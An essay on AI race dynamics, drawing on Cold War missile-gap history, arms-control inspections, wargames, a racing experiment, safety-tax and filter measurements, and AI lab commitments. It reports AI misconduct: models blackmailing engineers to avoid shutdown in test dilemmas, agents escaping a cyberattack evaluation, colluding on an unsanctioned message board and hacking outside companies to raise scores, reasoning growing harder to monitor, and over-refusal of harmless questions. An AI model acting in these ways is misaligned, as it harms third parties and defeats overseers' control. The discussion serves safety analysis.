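The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In November the Gaither Report, written by a panel of government advisers, warned that the United States was falling behind in missiles. Daniel Ellsberg, a young analyst, first worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation whose main client was the Air Force, in the summer of 1958. He and his colleagues feared that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate.

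| Estimate | Date it refers to | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| American intelligence, August 1958 | 1960 | 100 |
| American intelligence, August 1958 | 1961 or 1962 | perhaps 500 |
| CIA, as Ellsberg recalled it | 1961 | about 120 |
| State Department, as Ellsberg recalled it | 1961 | about 160 |
| American intelligence, September 1961 | September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Number in place, according to Ellsberg | 1961 | 4 |

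Ellsberg gave the two agencies' figures in an interview with The Real News Network and said that the Air Force's figure was much higher. The United States had about 40 ICBMs at the time, so the gap was roughly ten to one in its favour.

The 1958 figures described what Soviet industry could build, but analysts treated them as a forecast of what it would build because they assumed Moscow wanted to be able to strike first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". Ellsberg later reasoned that if the Soviets could have built hundreds of missiles and had built only four, they were probably not pursuing world conquest on Hitler's model.

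According to the CIA (1975), the long dispute came from an information gap and ended when agents, intercepted communications and photographs closed that gap in late 1961. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961) reports the first positive identification of Soviet launch complexes for long-range missiles. It also counts 39 launch operations at the main Soviet test site that year, with many more failures than before. Belfield dates the correction to June 1961, but according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, the June estimate was still cautious. President Kennedy did not learn until September that 50 to 100 missiles was "probably too high".

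The United States kept adding missiles even after the correction, and the Soviet Union soon did the same. A later intelligence estimate in the State Department's archive puts the Soviet force at 205 to 235 launchers by mid-1964. Belfield believes the scare brought large missile forces forward by about five years.

Belfield also blames the way the United States revealed what it knew. In October 1961, four days after Khrushchev withdrew an ultimatum over Berlin, a senior US defence official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced in a speech that there was no missile gap. Nine days after the speech, the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever tested, which Belfield treats as part of the Soviet response. That link is doubtful, because Khrushchev had announced the test before Gilpatric spoke. The speech more plausibly humiliated Khrushchev and made later agreements harder.

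### Checking whether a rival is racing

Belfield fears that AI researchers will one day back an all-out national project because they see perhaps a 10 percent chance that a dangerous rival will reach AGI first. He advises them to look for evidence of a rival project before backing their own. Signs of one might include leading researchers ceasing to publish, large amounts of computing power moving or changing use, and a jump in government spending. Spies could also help find evidence.

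The advice fits some of today's competitors better than others. American AI companies are clearly racing each other, since they release competing models every few months. It is much less clear whether China's government is racing towards superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues doubt it. American officials who infer that it is racing from China's engineers and computing power would repeat the mistake analysts made in 1958, when they assumed a rival was doing what it was merely able to do.

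Secrecy makes such errors last longer. The Air Force's figures prevailed in the 1950s partly because officials sidelined doubters in the Army and Navy. The government then classified the 1961 correction above top secret. Ellsberg wrote that access to secret estimates had misled him and his colleagues, who felt they knew more about the danger than Congress or the public. He and another young RAND analyst did not join the generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. Belfield has heard people who work on AI risk give the same reason for not saving for retirement.

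Two cases of overestimating a rival do not show that people usually make that mistake. One reader objected that the essay mentions cases of underestimation but draws no lesson from them. American officials, for example, expected the Soviet Union to take about ten years to build an atomic bomb, and it took four, with the help of espionage. Belfield replied that he had not tried to measure which error is more common, and that he wanted readers to ask whether they were in Ellsberg's position. The essay supports checking how close rivals are, but it gives no reason to assume that they are behind.

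### One treaty with inspectors and one without

The Soviet Union made the same kind of mistake about biological weapons. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans were ahead in genetics and would cheat. According to Belfield, this was at least part of why they broke the treaty themselves, with the largest biological weapons programme in history.

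The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Western governments had suspicions but little detail about the Soviet weapons programme until 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected. Inspections might have exposed the cheating sooner. They might also have shown Soviet leaders that the American programme really had ended, which Nixon's announcement alone did not.

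The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, while inspectors from the other side watched. Each country could also visit declared sites at short notice and keep inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories.

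The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made a legal long-range missile whose first stage looked much like a banned missile's. The treaty therefore let American inspectors measure what left the factory and, when necessary, look inside the canisters with imaging equipment. They could verify the ban without closing the factory or learning everything about the legal missile.

Inspections ended in 2001 under the treaty's terms. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. This fits the view that inspections had kept both sides honest, although relations had also become much worse.

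The missile treaty had inspectors and the biological treaty did not, but other differences could also help explain why the missile treaty succeeded. Missiles are large, they come from a few factories, and inspectors can count them as workers destroy them. A laboratory can grow anthrax with much the same equipment it uses to make vaccines, and the biological treaty had no inspectors partly because inspection would have been so difficult. Gorbachev also wanted the missile treaty enough to accept visits that earlier Soviet leaders had refused for decades, whereas generals, scientists and factory managers had an interest in keeping the biological programme going. Two treaties are too few to tell which of these differences mattered most.

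For an inspector, AI data centres resemble missile factories, while secret research on algorithms is more like work in a biological laboratory.

### Role-playing an AI race

*Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop game in which teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and companies, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. They compete and bargain over AI while moderators decide the result of each move. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 players, including former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within about an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where factories make the world's most advanced chips.

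The game's facilitators reviewed 43 sessions held over four years and found that races tended to destabilise the simulated world and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players often reached international agreements, but these then came under strain. Cybersecurity also mattered a great deal, as one would expect when teams can steal technology instead of building it. Unexpected crises could change the direction of a game.

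These findings rest on what facilitators noticed, so they are better evidence that something can happen than of how often it would happen. In the Paris session, the link between chip exports and an invasion was the moderator's judgment, which many experts would share, rather than something the players discovered. Organisers can also write an attitude to danger into the scenario. In one version of another AI exercise, an American leadership that is unusually competent and unusually worried about AI leads an international pause. In a different version, China has those qualities.

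RAND, where Ellsberg studied the missile gap, now runs exercises about AGI. Girven counts 52 two-hour sessions within about a year, using nine scenarios. Players spent more than 1,400 hours in these sessions in total, which works out to 13 or 14 players a session. RAND has since run hundreds of simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions of one scenario, in which the players advise the American president. They first receive intelligence reports that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support.

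The players' advice varied with their beliefs. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. This is the pattern predicted by Carlsmith's argument that fear of the technology makes restraint more attractive. But the players held these beliefs before the sessions, so the sessions do not show that changing someone's mind about the danger would change their advice.

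The players also disagreed about whether to believe the technical claims they were given, and they wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly. That ability would also have helped RAND's analysts in 1958. However, the players only receive a report of China's decision, so the exercise can show how Americans react to news of a Chinese sprint but not how China would respond to the Americans.

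### A race for small prizes

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives firmer numbers for a much simpler race. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people for the online experiment, and 340 finished it. Each participant played the role of a technology company racing against one opponent. In every round, each player chose either a safe move, which advanced them one step, or an unsafe move, which advanced them a step and a half. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

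Players also earned points in each round. Two safe players got 1 each, and two unsafe players got 2 each. When one played safe and the other unsafe, the safe player got 0.6 and the unsafe player got 2.4. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for a player who always played unsafe, and half that for one who played unsafe half the time.

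The table shows what a player could expect from always making the same choice in an average-length game of nine rounds, and how often players chose the unsafe move after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe choices made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
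| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

At the highest risk, two players who were always safe would score more than eight times as much as two who were always unsafe. Players still chose the unsafe move more than half the time. One reason may be that even one unsafe move could raise a player's expected score a lot. Against a rival who was always safe, a single unsafe move in nine rounds raised it from 59 points to 99, because it won the whole prize with only a 10 percent chance of a setback.

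Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent were no safer than those facing 60 percent, although the experimenters had predicted they would be. People's willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict how they played either. The group with a 10 percent risk was more reckless, but the experimenters added it later, and 69 percent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other groups. The differences between the groups are no longer statistically significant once the analysis controls for nationality and other characteristics.

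Players' choices were more clearly linked to their opponent's previous move. Players had about 2.3 times the odds of choosing an unsafe move if their opponent had just made one. Those who began with an unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe moves later. These exploratory results do not prove that one player's move caused the other's, but copying of this kind is common in experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

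The evidence for the result in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just been safe, the player who was behind was more likely to become unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. Players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival were instead estimated to be more reckless when they were ahead.

The rules also gave trailing players a good reason to be reckless. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could earn 1.4 extra points a round by playing unsafe, at no risk. Some of what looks like fear of falling behind may therefore be a sensible response to the rules. In a real race to AGI, however, a losing project can still cause a disaster.

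Players in the experiment also saw each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk after every round. Szilard and Ellsberg had to guess at all of these, as did the Soviet officials who assumed that the Americans would cheat. The experiment is therefore much more informative about how people respond to rivals they can see cutting corners than about how they respond to rivals who work in secret. Models of races differ on whether this kind of openness makes a race safer. Testing this with people would require a version of the game in which some players cannot see what their opponents are doing.

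## What safety costs and who is ahead

The rules of Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment made a safe player a third slower than an unsafe one. No rule sets the burden of safety for a real AI company, so researchers have to measure it. The burdens they measure include lower test scores, extra computing power and refusals that annoy customers, and not all of these slow a project down.

### Performance lost in training

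Developers first train a large language model to predict enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. In later stages, they train it to work through problems step by step and to refuse dangerous requests, but the training in refusal can make it worse at solving problems. This loss of ability is called an alignment tax, and *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces research on it back to a 2021 paper by Askell and others. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes early work in which training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions.

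Huang, Hu and colleagues (*Safety Tax*, 2025) measured the effect of safety training on s1.1-32B, an open model that other researchers had trained to reason. They trained it on 1,000 harmful questions, each paired with a refusal. Each refusal followed a long chain of reasoning in one version of the training and a short stock thought in the other. They then tested the model on mathematics, graduate-level science and 1,000 new harmful questions.

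| Stage | Average score on reasoning tests | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After further training on reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After further training on stock refusals instead | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training on stock refusals lowered the model's performance by more than reasoning training had raised it. Training on reasoned refusals took away about a third of that gain, and the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the questions. Either kind of refusal training took 15 minutes or less on eight processors, so the drawback was lost performance rather than labour. Reasoning training had more than tripled the rate of harmful answers. A careless developer who stopped after reasoning training would have had the most capable and most dangerous of the four models.

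Later methods do much better. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on safety and reasoning together. At each step it calculates which change would make the model safer and which would make it reason better. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning. Across five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, the average score fell from 65.50 to 64.82 for a model with 7 billion adjustable settings and rose from 73.35 to 73.84 for one with 14 billion. Average safety scores rose from 44 to 93 for the smaller model and from 66 to 94 for the larger.

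The changes in capability are too small to mean much. One of the five tests is a mathematics contest with 30 questions, and the larger model got one more of them right after safety training. Without that answer, its reported average would have fallen instead of rising. The smaller model's score dropped six points on one of the coding tests, which its average doesn't show.

Some of the tax also reappeared as unnecessary refusals. The smaller model's refusal rate on harmless questions that look dangerous rose from 4.67 percent to 22.33 percent, even though Sun and colleagues had trained it to recognise such questions. Without that extra training, the rate was 47.67 percent.

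Another approach adds safety material during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic documents to the text a model learns from and reports only a marginal effect on general ability. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises researchers to measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other. With current methods, a developer can teach a model to refuse harmful requests with little loss of measured ability, though the model may also refuse more harmless requests.

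### Filters

People can sometimes get around a model's trained refusals by wording a request cleverly, which is called a jailbreak. Anthropic therefore runs separate programs, called constitutional classifiers, that scan conversations for dangerous content such as help with biological or chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent but raised computing costs by 23.7 percent. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured that version's effect on ordinary users with a random sample of 5,000 conversations and found that refusals rose by 0.38 percent.

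Within about a year, Anthropic had reduced the extra computing power needed to roughly 1 percent. Its engineers first built a classifier that reads both sides of a conversation. This cut successful jailbreaks by more than half in tests but used 50 percent more computing power. They then put a check in front of it that uses much less computing power and relies on signals the model already produces while working on an answer. Only exchanges flagged by this check go on to the classifier. In a month of real use, the new system refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious vulnerability, but no method that worked on every kind of question.

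The cost of a safeguard can fall quickly once a company works on reducing it. Filters mainly raise the cost of serving customers, so they delay the next model only if they take computing power away from research. But they defend against people who misuse an AI and don't give the AI better goals.

### Staff, computing power and testing time

Companies publish much less about how they divide their resources. In July 2023 OpenAI committed 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence within four years, as one of the project's leaders explains in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). If OpenAI's computing power grew fivefold over those four years, that amount would end up as only 4 percent of the total. Leike and his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

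In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI, but gives no figure. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

Testing time appears to have shrunk. OpenAI said it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving testers only days with its newest models. Testing before release delays a product more than it delays research, because a company can train its next model while testers examine the last one. Such testing also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. The index advises OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before its staff use a model widely.

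In 2001, Yudkowsky forecast that Friendliness would take a tenth of programmers' hours. The share for Anthropic's current filters is well below that, while the shares for its first filters and OpenAI's pledge were about double it. The comparison is loose because companies don't publish programmers' hours, and because Yudkowsky assumed that a theory of Friendliness already existed. Today's safety work also produces refusals, filters and tests, which are less than the Friendliness he had in mind.

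### Why a more capable system may cost more

Most of these measurements concern whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests. A far more capable system might work for days without supervision, in situations its developers had not foreseen, so they would need its good behaviour to carry over from training.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines how well safety training carries over to new situations. In fictional dilemmas, earlier versions of Anthropic's model Claude had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Training Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values lowered it to 3 percent, and a larger set of them lowered it to about 1 percent. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce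 misconduct in separate audits.

A different set of examples, in which a person faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice, worked better. They matched the best result on the test with 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of about 85 million, and the resulting model also did better in an audit. Leading models train on trillions of tokens, so using 3 million cost almost nothing, and most of the expense was in finding the right examples.

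Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in a test for blackmail. The model hardly ever resorted to blackmail in that test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A hurried company might have stopped at this first remedy because the test scores looked excellent.

Lindsey, a member of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He added that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

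Lindsey also describes how an easy safety check, looking for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning, is becoming less effective. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. The alternative is to inspect the model's internal activity directly, but the methods for doing this still need improvement.

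Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, shares the concern about later systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he wrote that most current models were "pretty well aligned" but that he was still very worried about the future. In September 2026, Axios quoted him as saying that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

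Nobody can work out how much time a safety plan would take before the plan exists, but Amodei's case for pacing contains a rough guess. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would let developers greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If he is right, a company that waited alone could lose far more time to safety than the measurements of refusals and filters suggest.

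### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reports that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two outside companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They did this to get a higher score on the test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

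OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release, so even long testing before release would not have covered the prototype. OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days working on the company's premises and say in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that, apart from exceptions they note, OpenAI withheld nothing important to their conclusions. The independent analysis ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's to 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

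The incident is direct evidence that a leading company can build something it does not control. But the loss of control was temporary, and nobody was hurt. The agents were also taking a hacking test, so they were more likely to misbehave by hacking than they would be in other work. Amodei still thinks that more capable agents that were equally misaligned could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over computers across the whole internet. He also says that similar but less severe incidents have happened elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic.

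OpenAI also lost time, because it paused some of its work on new models. Companies usually expect safety work to slow them down, but accidents can slow them down too. A project that skips precautions saves time only if it avoids serious accidents or keeps working despite them.

### Whether careful companies have fallen behind

If carelessness were a large advantage, the companies with the worst safety records should be gaining on the rest. For its summer 2026 safety grades, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, had seven independent experts assess nine companies on 37 indicators. The table shows these grades alongside each company's position in the capability race. Scores run from 0 to 4.3, and existential safety means preparation for AI that could threaten humanity as a whole.

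| Company | Overall safety score | Overall grade | Existential safety | Position in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | Leading group |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | Leading group |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | Leading group |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | Behind the American leaders |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | Among the best-known Chinese developers |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | Major Chinese developer |
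| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | Behind the American leaders |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | Among the best-known Chinese developers |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | Leading European developer |

The three companies with the best safety grades also make the strongest public models. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on its general index and Meta's Muse Wonder 44. Safety work at this level has not stopped a company from leading. This doesn't show that the safety work helped, since other differences between the companies could explain the pattern.

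Money is one explanation for why the leading companies also do more on safety. A rich company can pay for both safety researchers and enormous training runs, and a leading company has the revenue to keep doing so. But Meta and xAI are also rich and do worse on both safety and capability, so money is not the whole explanation. Talent may matter too, if skilled researchers who worry about the risks prefer colleagues who share their concern. American restrictions on advanced chips also hold back Chinese developers' models, for reasons unrelated to safety.

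Customers also pay for some kinds of safety, such as an AI agent that won't delete their files or leak their secrets. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety, but customer demand gives them much less incentive to prevent dangers customers can't yet notice.

The grades are also an imperfect measure of care. Safety frameworks, governance and information sharing account for 18 of the 37 indicators, so a company can improve its score considerably by publishing better documents. As eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out, the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. OpenAI had the best result of any company in risk assessment, but the reviewers considered evidence only up to June 3, about three weeks before the period covered by the independent investigation at OpenAI.

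A more basic problem is that the table compares companies that take more or fewer precautions while racing, so it can't show what would happen to a careful one that waited until its safety work was finished. None of these companies has waited, and none got better than a D+ for existential safety. The index also covers only companies that are still competing, so it leaves out any team that stopped because it decided it couldn't build AGI safely, as MIRI roughly did.

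### How large the leads are

The order of the three American leaders depends on the test. ARC-AGI-3 measures how well an AI works out unfamiliar tasks. On the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. All three companies released major models in the autumn of 2026, so any public lead among them is probably weeks or a few months.

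Other gaps appear somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The two gaps now largely overlap because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but the estimates cover different periods, and some of the earlier open models were American. Axios describes the Chinese open-weight models as closing the gap, though they still appear to be some months behind.

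| Gap | Rough size | What makes it uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Weeks to a few months | The order changes with the test, and the companies have unreleased models |
| Between closed and open-weight models | Several months | Developers of open models can learn from the outputs of closed ones |
| Between the United States and China | Several months | Public tests don't show computing power or secret projects |

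These figures all compare released models. In September 2026, within a week of releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revealed that it had a more powerful unreleased model. If one company keeps its best model private for three months and another does so for one month, the gap between their public releases will differ from the real gap by two months.

Even the longer leads leave little time for safety work. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, Amodei imagined that the United States was two years ahead and could spend six months making its AI safe. He hoped that restrictions on chip exports would create such a margin. The same share of a seven-month lead would be less than two months. The lead would also have to belong to the whole country, because a single American company that stopped for two months could easily lose its place to another.

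Amodei, like Carlsmith, points out that one law can bind all the American companies but not both the United States and China. The American companies, which have the smallest leads over one another, are therefore the ones a government could most easily hold to a common standard.

### Copying and theft

A rival can close part of the gap with the leader while avoiding much of the cost of the leader's research. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The new model learns much of the skill those answers show. This process doesn't transfer the original company's filters, because they run separately on that company's computers. It also doesn't transfer the company's monitoring, its rules about who may use the model or its ability to close accounts.

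Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can make a model both more capable and more dangerous. DeepSeek published smaller models, including some from Alibaba's Qwen family, that it had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model, R1. Huang and colleagues compared one of them with an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. The distilled model scored 55.6 percent on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 40.4 percent for the ordinary one. But it also gave harmful answers to 50.7 percent of harmful questions, compared with 16.7 percent for the ordinary one. R1's safeguards were weak, so distilling a well-guarded model might give a different result.

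Amodei told ChinaTalk that people can often recognize a distilled model because it shares the original's mannerisms, and he hoped researchers could develop a statistical test for these similarities. Some companies hide their models' detailed reasoning to make copying harder. Amodei declined to say whether reports that DeepSeek had copied OpenAI's models were accurate.

A rival gains much more by stealing the model itself. A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy can run it, study it and train it further. The tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the weights, so a stolen model would still refuse them at first. Further training can remove that tendency, even by accident, as the jump in harmful answers after reasoning training suggests. If a developer releases the weights openly, anyone can do all of this. Amodei therefore judges both cases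 by how powerful the model is, and says he would not want a very powerful one to reach China through theft or open release.

Distillation rarely puts a rival ahead, because the rival is learning from a model that already exists, but it shortens the lead that a careful company might have used for safety work. Stealing the leader's weights is more dangerous, since a careless project could start from the leader's position and continue without the leader's precautions. A company that slows down must therefore also protect its weights, and strict security slows its researchers further.

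Rivals can also copy safety methods. Amodei said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's methods for making AI more reliable. But a rival has an obvious motive to copy a stronger model, and it needs some other motive to copy a precaution, such as customer demand, regulation or fear of an accident.

### AI that does AI research

A lead could matter much more if AI takes over the work of improving AI. Amodei writes that progress has been drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. The companies' own measurements are more mixed.

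OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the AI research intern the company announced in September can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but the company did not expect overall progress to speed up by as much. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), examined where the agents succeed. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex programming tasks for the software that runs finished models.

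A 46 percent success rate might not make research much faster. If these tasks made up all of OpenAI's research, and agents completed 46 percent of it instantly while people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.85 times as fast. The true gain could be smaller, because people have to check the agents' work, or larger, if agents also run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

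According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. But at the end of November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported. In both accounts AI does a large share of the coding, but they differ on how much this speeds up progress.

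In Gan's fast scenario, a rival on the same path falls further behind in ability but stays three months behind in time. The gap in time changes only if the projects differ in some other way. A project with more computing power can run more automated researchers and pull further ahead. A leader that runs short of computing power or easy improvements may lose ground. A rival that stole the leader's automated researcher would have both a copy of the current model and a way to produce the next one.

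Faster research also lets rivals gain more ground during a delay of any given length. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. A rival working at its usual speed would make six weeks of progress in that time. If AI tripled its research speed, the rival would make as much progress as it used to make in 18 weeks. Some safety work takes a certain amount of time however fast research becomes, such as watching how agents behave over several weeks or letting outside inspectors investigate. As research speeds up, a careless project would gain more by skipping such work.

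AI could offset this by speeding up safety research too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known problems, including deception and a tendency to flatter users. The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on small models in runs of about 30 minutes on a single processor. The best methods significantly reduced all ten problems, largely preserved the models' general ability and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They did better than the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

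Each of those problems already had a public benchmark, so the agents could check whether a change had helped. Chen and colleagues note that an automated researcher can be dangerous when only fallible human judgment can catch its errors before they reach the finished system. Developers have no reliable benchmark for detecting hidden goals in an AI much more capable than they are.

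## What companies have promised and done on their own

The American companies are so close together that any of them could lose its place by stopping for a few months. Even so, OpenAI promised in 2018 to stop competing under certain conditions. Most later promises included exceptions that applied if a rival was careless. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work, although no rival had to do the same.

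### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its charter, OpenAI worries that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It leaves the details to case-by-case agreements but suggests that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

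The promise doesn't depend on the other project promising anything in return. It could make a race safer if rivals believed it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a trailing team that would be glad to see a careful rival succeed has an enmity close to zero, so the leader can take every precaution and still finish first.

Almost every term in the clause requires a judgement, however, and OpenAI doesn't say who makes it. Outsiders can't easily estimate a project's chance of success, and "assisting" could mean anything from sharing research to handing over computing power. In a close race, two companies that had both made this promise could each wait for the other to pull ahead, and neither would have to stop. The clause also covers only a careful leader, so OpenAI would be free to race a careless project that was about to build AGI first.

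Amodei, who worked at OpenAI at the time, had argued for the clause. When Microsoft was about to invest in 2019, his top safety demand was to keep it, according to the business newsletter Tech Brew. Altman agreed, but as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes a New Yorker article in which Amodei recalls thinking that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. OpenAI could still have stopped competing or shared its research, but it could no longer promise to join a rival.

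OpenAI's board approached Anthropic about a merger in November 2023, just after firing Altman, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*. The board also wanted Amodei to replace Altman, so the approach looks more like a search for new leadership than an attempt to honour the charter. Amodei turned the board down.

The clause survived OpenAI's conversion to a more conventional for-profit structure in October 2025. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new company to publish the charter as the principles by which it will carry out its mission. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the original plan, welcomed this as a renewed commitment. It added that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which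 does not include it.

OpenAI published a new set of principles in April 2026 that leaves out the promise to step aside, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said that five core principles guide its work and linked to the new set.

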